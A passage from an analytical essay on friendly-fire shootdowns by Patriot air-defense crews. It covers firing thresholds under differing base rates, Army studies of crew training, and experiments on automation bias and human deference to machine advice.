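P(evidence if missile) ÷ P(evidence if friend) ≥ (friends ÷ missiles) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence favors a missile. If the two errors were equally harmful, firing under the 2003 figures would require evidence at least 4,556 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. (The Defense Science Board rounded the ratio to 4,000 to 1.) But Bertuccelli estimated that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, and a lost aircraft fewer than ten. If missing a missile is 100 times as harmful as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the required ratio falls to 46.

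If the harm assigned to each error stays the same, a heavy attack with one missile for every friendly aircraft gives a threshold of 0.01, so the system should fire unless the evidence favors a friend by more than 100 to 1. Whatever harm the commander assigns to each error, the evidence required to fire is 4,556 times as strong in the 2003 airspace as in that attack.

The invented speed rule shows what happens when the setting stays the same. If a missed missile counts as ten lost jets, the best speed limit is about 287 meters per second with 410 jets and 410 missiles, and about 350 with 410 jets and only nine missiles. The table gives expected losses using the same weighting.

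| Setting | Heavy attack: 410 missiles | Mostly friendly sky: 9 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Fire above 287 m/s | 143 | 95 |
| Fire above 350 m/s | 660 | 24 |
| Never fire | 4,100 | 90 |

In the mostly friendly sky, the setting for a heavy attack does slightly more harm than never firing. But the stricter setting would be a serious mistake in a heavy attack, so the designers who prepared Patriot for that case had good reason to accept false alarms. The problem in 2003 was that the operating procedures still assumed a heavy attack.

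An earlier Defense Science Board report (1996) noted that, over a whole battle, "minimum casualties is not necessarily the same as minimum fratricide". A force that never fires has no fratricide but loses many people to the enemy, while one that fires at everything kills its own. Total losses are lowest somewhere in between. Better identification lets a commander fire more freely without raising the risk to friendly forces.

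How much harm a miss does also depends on whether other defenses could stop the attacker. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts the defense of an aircraft carrier, where one attacker can do enormous damage, with NATO's plans for defending a large area with several layers of fighters and missiles. Carrier crews assumed in wartime that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show otherwise. Area defenders could let a doubtful aircraft pass because the next layer would have another chance to stop it.

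Bertuccelli's figure of thousands of deaths suits a chemical missile aimed at a city or a large base. It fits the Tornado case poorly, because an anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at the battery's radar, where nobody works during a battle. The missile might still have hit the crew's shelter if it was close enough, and losing the radar would have exposed whatever the battery was defending, but the likely harm was much lower than from a chemical warhead. Anti-radiation missiles were probably also rarer than ballistic missiles, since the Defense Science Board's summary of the war counts nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Both points support the British board's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been tighter.

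According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Larry Lewis of CNA has argued for "tactical patience", which means accepting more risk to machines to be surer of a target. In the formula, this means giving the loss of a machine less weight than the loss of a crew. That choice is easiest to justify when nobody is near the machine and it isn't protecting anyone.

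Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about scientific evidence in general, conclude that setting such a threshold requires base rates as well as values. A commander who judges a missed missile to be ten times as bad as a lost jet still needs to know how common missiles are relative to friendly aircraft before deciding how readily the system should fire.

### What a human check is worth

Suppose an operator reviews each target before launch and catches 90 percent of the false alarms. With the speed limit at 350 meters per second, the nine mistaken shots when most aircraft are friendly would fall to about one. An operator who always approves the machine's choice would catch none, so the review would only add delay.

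A careful operator will also reject some real missiles. If the operator rejected one in twenty of the missiles the rule had correctly selected, the expected loss would fall only from 24 jets to 19. If the crew also lowered the speed limit to 325, the machine would flag more tracks, the operator would reject more of them, and the expected loss would fall to about 13 jets.

These gains require the operator to make different mistakes from the machine. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a fault that also misleads the operator, such as a false track that looks like a missile on every display. The operator catches 90 percent of the other half, so 55 percent of the false alarms remain. A second operator with the same display would reduce that only to 50.5 percent. If both operators' errors were fully independent of the machine's, 1 percent would remain.

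An operator therefore gains more from a new source of information than from a second look at the same one. In the Tornado shootdown, a controller who had followed the jet since takeoff would have been a better check than another soldier in the same shelter. The agreement among three sites before the Hornet shootdown was weak evidence for the same reason.

According to the 1996 Defense Science Board report, the rule for American fighter pilots in the 1991 Gulf War required three things before firing: no friendly IFF reply, positive evidence that the aircraft was hostile, such as its radar emissions, and agreement from an outside source such as a radar plane. No friendly aircraft were shot down by friendly fire in that war, but the enemy sent up few aircraft, so the record is not a hard test of the rule. The rule also kept the Navy's F-18s out of some of the fighting because they lacked the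 necessary equipment. The Navy later spent more than $200 million putting IFF interrogators into 450 of them.

According to Brookings, Patriot crews now have to order every shot at an airplane, helicopter or cruise missile manually, but they typically leave the system in automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Crews therefore control the shots in the categories where the computer should place friendly aircraft, but this would not have protected the Tornado or the Hornet, which the computer had classified as missiles.

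Operators could understandably fall into always agreeing with the computer, since someone who approved every engagement in 2003 would have been right nine times out of eleven. But the computer's labels were less reliable than that record suggests, because the displays also showed many false tracks that nobody fired at.

### What rules over radar data leave out

A firing rule can use only the facts people choose to give it. As the invented Aegis rule showed, those facts can include behavior but not intent, and a returning friendly pilot may behave like an attacker.

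A single track's speed, height, course and IFF record also don't include the base rate. They don't show that there are thousands of friendly flights for every missile, or that a strike force is due back in ten minutes. People can add some of this context by changing the settings or marking out a corridor. The Defense Science Board recommended in 1996 that commanders vary the evidence they require with time and place, and wrote that combat identification "is not a fixed, rigid rule set". Someone then has to notice when the assumptions behind a setting no longer hold.

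A yes-or-no condition also ignores uncertainty in its inputs. With a limit of 350 meters per second, the rule treats a track measured at 351 the same as one at 900, even if the radar's error is 20 meters per second. Likewise, a "no IFF reply" condition treats all silent tracks the same, whatever the reason for the silence.

Designers can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum track quality, or by using scores, as Patriot does for identification. They could also write a rule that prevents firing when the battery's own IFF equipment is faulty. But each safeguard addresses only a kind of doubt that someone foresaw and that a sensor can report.

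### People misjudge the odds too

A person can consider the flight schedule, a lost radio link or an odd track, but may weigh them incorrectly. Landy notes that people are bad at choosing a threshold when one answer is much more common than the other, which is the situation an air defense crew faces.

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested how well people set an alarm's threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students decided whether to produce or discard simulated products, with only a red or green signal to guide them. The researchers told all the students how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. The students set the signal's threshold and could change it after every ten products.

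None of the groups found the best settings. Those who came closest also saw how likely a product was to be faulty when the signal was red and sound when it was green. The equivalent for a Patriot crew would be a display of how often tracks with a given label had turned out to be friendly. That might help operators more than the system's hit rate, though results from students sorting products are weak evidence about soldiers who fear for their lives.

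Earlier experiments had found that people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, which researchers call "sluggish beta". A crew with this habit would become somewhat more careful when most aircraft are friendly, but not nearly as careful as a 4,000-to-1 ratio requires. Because Patriot crews kept using automatic mode after false tracks had appeared, Bertuccelli suspected that they had not changed their threshold at all. This is weak evidence, since the crews were following procedures that others had written.

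Recent events also affect people's judgment. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes training exercises in which gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. A computer rule stays the same after an attack unless someone changes its settings, even if the rule is wrong for the situation.

Fratricide can also happen when a human decides to fire. On March 1, 2026, U.S. time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air Data News cited reports that investigators suspected the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, who may have fired three missiles. If so, the three shots were not independent of one another, just as three readings from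 one radar are not.

Such cases show that people make these errors, but not whether they make them more or less often than a firing rule would. To compare the two, researchers would have to give crews and the rule the same tracks, including a realistic number of friendly aircraft, and count both misses and false alarms.

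## What studies of Patriot crews found

The Army's main study of Patriot crews after the invasion of Iraq did not make that comparison. It worked backward from the two shootdowns to examine how the Army had come to have crews who would make such mistakes.

### What the general asked for

Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked in an email how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley quotes him describing their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane suspected that the operators lacked vigilance, did not take in what their displays showed, and had "absolute trust in automation".

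Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. The boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the incidents. Vane wanted to know instead how the air defense branch had got into a situation where the incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable".

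A study that starts from that question can identify what led to the accidents, but it is unlikely to conclude that they were mostly bad luck. The team's diagnosis also closely matched Vane's initial one, as Hawley points out. Vane may have been right, but the match would be stronger evidence of that if the team had not heard his view first.

The team's explanation begins with Patriot's designers, who automated functions with little regard for the effect on operators. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation". Operators got the leftover tasks, and few people checked whether a person could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested this. It also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions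 at batteries and battalions. In Hawley's view, all this had made crews prone to automation bias before the war began.

In October 2004 the team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, rather than the computer, made the final decision to fire, and that it reconsider how much expertise the role required. A month later the Defense Science Board gave similar advice and added that training should include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

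### How operators become monitors

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) presents the research behind Hawley's argument and is a later version of the 1992 paper in which he warned the Army about automation. It reviews other people's research, much of it from aviation and industry, and contains no new data on Patriot crews. The 2005 text also discusses the 2003 war, so readers cannot use it to check exactly what Hawley had predicted before the war.

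Operators of older systems worked through each engagement by hand, while the operator of a highly automated system watches a computer do the work and steps in when it makes a mistake. Engineers call this newer role supervisory control.

According to the review, even highly motivated operators struggle to pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little is happening on it. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) report in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* that deployed Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Designers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but people can write down readings without thinking about what they mean.

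Operators who mostly watch also get less practice. When something unusual happens, they take longer to notice it and work out what to do. Over time they may also lose the skills they would need to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist whom the review cites, suggested that early automated systems had relied on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

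Training could make up for some of this, but the Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for its "rote drills". Drills work well for setting up a launcher, because the steps come in a known order. In an air battle, the crew has to decide which step comes next from evidence that may be incomplete or wrong. A crew that performs its drills quickly may believe it is ready for combat without having practiced disagreeing with the computer's output. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

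Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew can veto every shot. The Pentagon requires "positive human control" of such weapons but has never clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials have accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

The half-hour limit applies to noticing rare events, so it fits the Hornet shootdown, where monitoring was poor, better than the Tornado shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track but did not doubt its label.

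In 2007 Hawley put the decision time in the Tornado engagement at less than 10 seconds, but the British board said the crew had about a minute. They may have started counting at different points. If 10 seconds is right, better judgment would have helped much less, because even an expert would have had little time to use it.

### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from Donald Norman, who studies how people use machines. It describes automation that handles ordinary cases but leaves the most unusual ones to a person who has had little practice. This middle ground lies between manual control, where operators practice constantly and know what is going on, and automation reliable enough to need no supervision.

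The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided this range into ten levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto. These levels correspond roughly to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

A more accurate computer could make the whole system worse if its operator becomes less watchful. As a hypothetical example, suppose a computer misclassifies 10 tracks in every 1,000, and an alert operator catches 5 of them. An upgrade cuts the computer's errors to 7, but the operator, now less watchful, catches only 1. Six errors then get through instead of five. If the upgrade had cut the errors to 1, the system would have improved even if the operator caught nothing. Whether an upgrade makes the system worse therefore depends on how quickly operators get worse as the computer gets better, which Hawley's team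 did not measure.

Hawley expects Patriot to remain in the middle ground for the foreseeable future. In 2004 his team recommended more expertise, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and he said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If that is right, training alone cannot solve the problem, and the Army would also need to limit what the machine can do without a person's consent.

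### Skills that faded and skills that crews never had time to learn

The Army's center for lessons learned gave a simpler explanation for some of the crews' weaknesses in a 2003 briefing, prepared soon after the invasion and before Hawley's study began. According to Government Executive, the center reported that Patriot control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

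In this account, the skills faded because crews had stopped practicing against aircraft, whereas Hawley's review attributes the decline to the computer taking over the work. Both could have happened. If the lack of practice against aircraft was the main problem, the Army could fix much of it by adding more aircraft to exercises, without changing the automation. The passages that Government Executive quotes include no test scores, so they do not show how far the skills had declined.

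The briefing also said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice to run Patriot manually. But the Army also calls units "autonomous" when they are cut off from headquarters, so the sentence may have been about communications.

Three years later, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long people trained for similar jobs. The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts, and all the figures include on-the-job training.

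| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| U.S. air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

The researchers cited an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Nine months at that pace is 1,875 hours. An American assistant got fewer hours of practice than that, because more than half of the initial 19-week course covered maintenance.

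Israeli crews also had to keep passing practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. The comparison shows that two other organizations thought such work needed much longer preparation. It does not include error rates, so it does not show whether the extra months prevented mistakes.

### What the Army changed, and what lasted

The most direct change was a later setting called Weapon Safe, which gave operators a better way to prevent automatic fire than the launcher standby that had failed in the Hornet shootdown. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the setting, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to engaging a track. With it on, the order to ready the launchers should not have been enough to fire at the Hornet, though a crew that believed the track's label could still have consented.

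The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two operators in a battery's control station to a larger team at the battalion, like the one on an Aegis cruiser. It tested this arrangement together with new software meant to fix problems from the war. The unit trained for the test from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and completed the scheduled training events, but its crews did not reach their performance goals.

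Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft happened again during the test, as did the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost data links. Hawley found that they were "still all-too-frequent". His team had warned that poor preparation would undermine the results, and it makes them hard to interpret because the errors could have come from the software, the new team arrangement, the crews' lack of skill or some combination of these.

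Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defense school to show what better training might look like. They used simulators, new lessons and experienced soldiers as instructors. Trainees practiced specific skills under close supervision and got feedback on why each decision was right or wrong. Hawley reports that the results were positive. Units could acquire the simulators afterward, but there was "little follow-up" on the teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment.

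Hawley's 2007 report suggests one reason the equipment lasted but the training did not. When a test exposed a fault in equipment, the program manager had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracked progress. When a test exposed a fault in training, the evaluator could tell the training commands but could not require them to respond.

Crew certification had a similar weakness. Before the war, the Army judged crews' readiness largely by whether they could carry out set procedures. The 2006 training report recommended testing crews on complete air battles of known difficulty. By 2019, according to Drzymala and colleagues, evaluations often measured results, such as whether a crew had destroyed an incoming missile or avoided a fratricide. That is closer to the real job, but a crew can get the right result by luck or by following a computer that happens to be right. The researchers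 recommended adding standard measures of the skills behind the result.

Training later included incidents like those of 2003. This helps most if crews learn to recognize the general kind of problem. The 2006 report warned that surprises can become routine, and that trainees start to "game" a scenario after about three uses. A crew could learn to spot a repeat of the Tornado incident and still miss an error that looked different.

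In 2017, Hawley judged that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and had mostly just added to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He thought perhaps the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

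Other researchers found some of the same weaknesses. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, wrote that most air defenders' training still emphasized technical skills over decision-making. They built a desktop program to teach Patriot crews how experts handle unclear situations, and tried it with soldiers at Fort Bragg. The soldiers' ratings of their own skills improved significantly in six of eleven areas. This result is encouraging, though people who feel more skilled do not necessarily make better decisions about whether to fire.

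### What soldiers themselves considered the main problem

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for an Army-funded study. They gave each soldier cards naming eight problems and asked the soldier to rank them by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Not understanding and combining critical information | 5.6 |
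| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two jobs at once | 2.8 |

Most soldiers said they would not simply go along with the computer, because their training had stressed how severe the consequences could be. This suggests that they had absorbed the Army's message about trust. It is weaker evidence that they no longer overtrusted the system, since people are not always aware of their own biases. The warrant officers, who are the Army's technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

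The soldiers' top concern may also cause automation bias. An operator who does not know how a fault affects the display has little reason to question what it shows. The researchers concluded that operators can rely too much on the computer because they lack knowledge rather than because they are uncritical. If so, telling crews to be skeptical will not help much unless they also learn when and why the computer makes mistakes.

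The 15 operators in the study averaged 2.9 years of experience with Patriot. That is longer than the two years of full-time practice in the 2006 estimate, but years in a Patriot unit include a lot of time away from the console. Many soldiers said they had mainly taught themselves how the system worked, particularly on deployments. Their answers concern Patriot's own control stations and may not apply to crews that use the newer IBCS.

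### Did the crews trust too much or follow orders?

The same facts support an explanation that relies much less on psychology, in which the crews followed their training, orders and procedures, and those instructions were at fault. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted within the rules. Hawley also writes that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. On this reading, "absolute trust in automation" describes the Army's policy better than the operators' state of mind.

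Hawley accepts much of this. His team traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and warned against blaming the operators too much. The disagreement is about how many errors better rules would prevent. If the instructions were the main fault, narrower firing criteria and an order to question doubtful labels should prevent most of them, but if people are poor at supervising automation, many should continue even after the Army changes the instructions.

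The errors continued in later tests, which seems to support Hawley's explanation. But the crews in the 2006 test were badly prepared, and dropped tracks and lost data links could mislead a crew whatever its attitude toward automation. The later tests, as Hawley describes them, do not settle the question either. Crews may do badly when events depart from the script because they trust the computer, because they have learned only the script, or because the situation is hard.

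The claim that crews obeyed procedure also fits the Tornado shootdown better than the Hornet shootdown. Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures before the Hornet was shot down. If Hawley is right that the tactical director did not mean to fire, the director misunderstood or forgot what the system would do in its current mode. That mistake is closer to the soldiers' top concern, an incomplete understanding of the system, than to obedience or excessive trust.

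The study also had no control group. The Patriot crews that made nine successful engagements in the same war came from the same branch and had the same training and culture of trust, so trust alone can't explain why two engagements went wrong. The computer's errors explain that, and trust may explain why nobody stopped the shots. Only a controlled comparison of crews with different training could show how often a more skeptical crew would have stopped such shots.

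Hawley's judgment deserves weight because he had decades of experience with Patriot and his team could read inquiry documents that outsiders could not. But he had also warned about these dangers in 1992, which gave him a reason to see the accidents as confirmation. Still, he criticized his own profession too. His team reviewed about 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they never discussed the loss of effective human control or the need for greater expertise.

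Hawley's reports from 2005 to 2017 repeat the same conclusions, but they should not count as separate confirmations because they draw on largely the same investigation and experience. The 2003 briefing and the 2019 interviews provide more independent support for the narrower claim that crews lacked some of the knowledge and skills they needed. Hawley says specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors automation will lead to, but are very weak at predicting when or how often those errors will happen. The Army therefore can't use his studies to determine how many shootdowns longer training or a different operating mode would prevent.

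## What experiments show about automation bias

Hawley's team could not see how the same crews would have acted without the computer. Experimenters can get closer to that comparison because they know the right answer to every question, choose when the machine gives a wrong answer, and can have other people do the same task unaided.

### Flying with and without a computer's prompts

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

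Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
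|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events (errors of omission), while those without it missed 3 percent. Aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions they received (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Unaided students received no wrong instructions.

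Over all 100 events, the aided group did better than the unaided group. The published abstract reports that the unaided group did better, which is true of the events where the aid failed. The aid added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and led to about 6 fewer on the faulty ones. If the students had behaved the same way at any error rate, the aid would have stopped helping once about one event in five was faulty. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier analyses of many studies that put the limit at about 70 percent reliability.

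Both limits weight all errors equally. If following one wrong instruction did as much harm as missing ten ordinary events, the aid in this experiment would have done more harm than good, even though it was right 88 times in 100. An air defense crew faces a similar imbalance when following a wrong instruction can kill a pilot.

The students estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Since these students already knew the aid was fallible, telling operators that a machine can be wrong may not be enough to prevent such errors.

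Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but did not significantly reduce omissions. The finding about second crew members is a reason not to count the second operator in a Patriot control station as a separate safeguard.

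Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterward, they said the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

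Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This tendency could mislead accident investigators who have to rely on witnesses, as they did after the Hornet shootdown.

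### Recommendations about targets

Flight tasks differ from choosing whom to shoot. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match friendly units with enemy targets. Sometimes the computer only organized the relevant information, and sometimes it recommended a choice. It was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

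Correct automation made people faster. In the 80 percent condition, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, while in the 60 percent condition both reduced it. People who receive information still have to compare the options and may notice an error as they do, whereas a recommendation lets them skip the comparison. Patriot's ranked queue of targets is closer to a recommendation.

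Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested an aid for foot soldiers that works much like IFF. A device on the rifle sends a query to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not know.

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarized three experiments on such aids for a Canadian defense research project. People's trust often did not match the aid's reliability, but it still guided how they used the aid. In the third experiment, a symbol that visibly degraded as the information became less reliable helped people tell friend from enemy. An air defense display could similarly draw doubtful hostile labels differently from well-supported ones. This would help only if the computer could identify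 the doubtful labels, which it may fail to do because a false track can look like a good one.

### What a change of answer measures

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 ordinary adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

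Respondents then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more pictures, in which some of the airplane's features were hidden. After the respondent answered, an adviser gave an opinion. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The respondent could then keep the first answer or change it, except in a control condition that offered no advice.

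A change of answer is not an error in itself. When the adviser disagrees with the respondent, there are four possible results:

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent changes answer | Over-reliance (automation bias, if the adviser is a machine) | Correct use |
| Respondent keeps answer | Correct rejection | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion, if the adviser is a machine) |

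Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. An experiment has to count both this error and automation bias, because a person can avoid one of them completely by always accepting the advice or always rejecting it.

Respondents changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. This understates how often they yielded to advice that contradicted them, because they had no reason to change an answer when the advice agreed with it. The advice was right about half the time, so it contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, regardless of the respondent's skill. If respondents rarely changed answers that the advice confirmed, they yielded in roughly 46 percent of disagreements.

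Some of this deference was unrelated to machines. Participants changed more answers on the advice of a human analyst than on that of an algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but the reverse was true when the adviser was described as still in training.

The main finding was that respondents with a moderate background in AI were more likely to change an answer after AI advice than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent at the lowest scores, peaked at 25 percent in between, and fell to 16 percent at the highest. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand.

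The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so a fall at the top could mean either better judgment or more stubbornness. Another result favors better judgment. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. But people were not randomly assigned to learn about AI, so those who had may differ in other ways.

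### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
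|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. In the model, cadets had about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice than the public.

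The gap may be wider than the table shows, because respondents whose first answer already matched the wrong advice had no right answer to give up. If respondents did as well in these rounds as in practice, the public's first answers were right 52 percent of the time and the cadets' 77 percent. On that assumption, the public gave up about 35 percent of their right answers and the cadets about 11 percent.

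Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record than the matched public group did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as in training. The description made almost no difference to the public group.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, at 44 and 45 percent. Those figures probably include many people who had nothing to reject. The public's 718 cases come from 1,592 rounds. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, the 718 cases would be 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice, but about half of the respondents would already have had the right answer and kept it. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether cadets reject good advice more or less often than civilians.

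The study also cannot show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were volunteers from one course who earned a little extra credit, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They also knew more about AI and were much better at the task. The researchers suggest training as a likely explanation but say they cannot prove it.

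People deferred much more often in an experiment with a harder task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants made a final identification and chose whether to fire a simulated missile. Participants were told that the robot could make mistakes, but they did not know its advice was random.

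When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 in the second 67 percent of the time. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second, which is worse than guessing. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them at first. They could not look at the picture again, unlike the cadets in the easier rounds.

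### Why accuracy can make people less careful

More accurate aids usually cause fewer errors. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were "constantly highly accurate" than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who use an aid that is nearly always right get almost no practice in catching mistakes, unlike those whose aid is sometimes poor, who get it regularly.

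The review compared aids whose accuracy stayed constant with aids whose accuracy varied. This comparison does not show that each improvement in an aid makes its users less careful, much less that more errors get through in total.

Effort helps explain why people check less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand times, a user has to make a thousand checks, on average, to find one error, so skipping any single check can seem sensible. But in air defense, an operator who skips a check to save effort puts a pilot at risk.

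Planners for a system like Patriot therefore cannot assume that operators will catch a fixed share of the computer's errors. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer caught 90 percent of false alarms, which cut nine mistaken shots to about one. A reviewer who performed like Skitka's students would catch 35 percent and let about six through. At the rate roughly estimated for the cadets, about one would again get through. Exercises that include wrong labels at irregular intervals might keep operators in practice, although none of these experiments tested that on air defense crews.

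### When is reliance a bias?

Calling reliance a bias implies that the person should have done something else. In a task with two possible answers, one standard is accuracy. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

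This is more than one half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Suppose the adviser is right 70 percent of the time. A civilian who scores 52 percent should defer to the adviser, who will be right in 68 percent of their disagreements. For a cadet who scores 77 percent, that figure is only 41 percent, so the cadet should not defer. Even if both reasoned well, the civilian would follow more wrong advice than the cadet.

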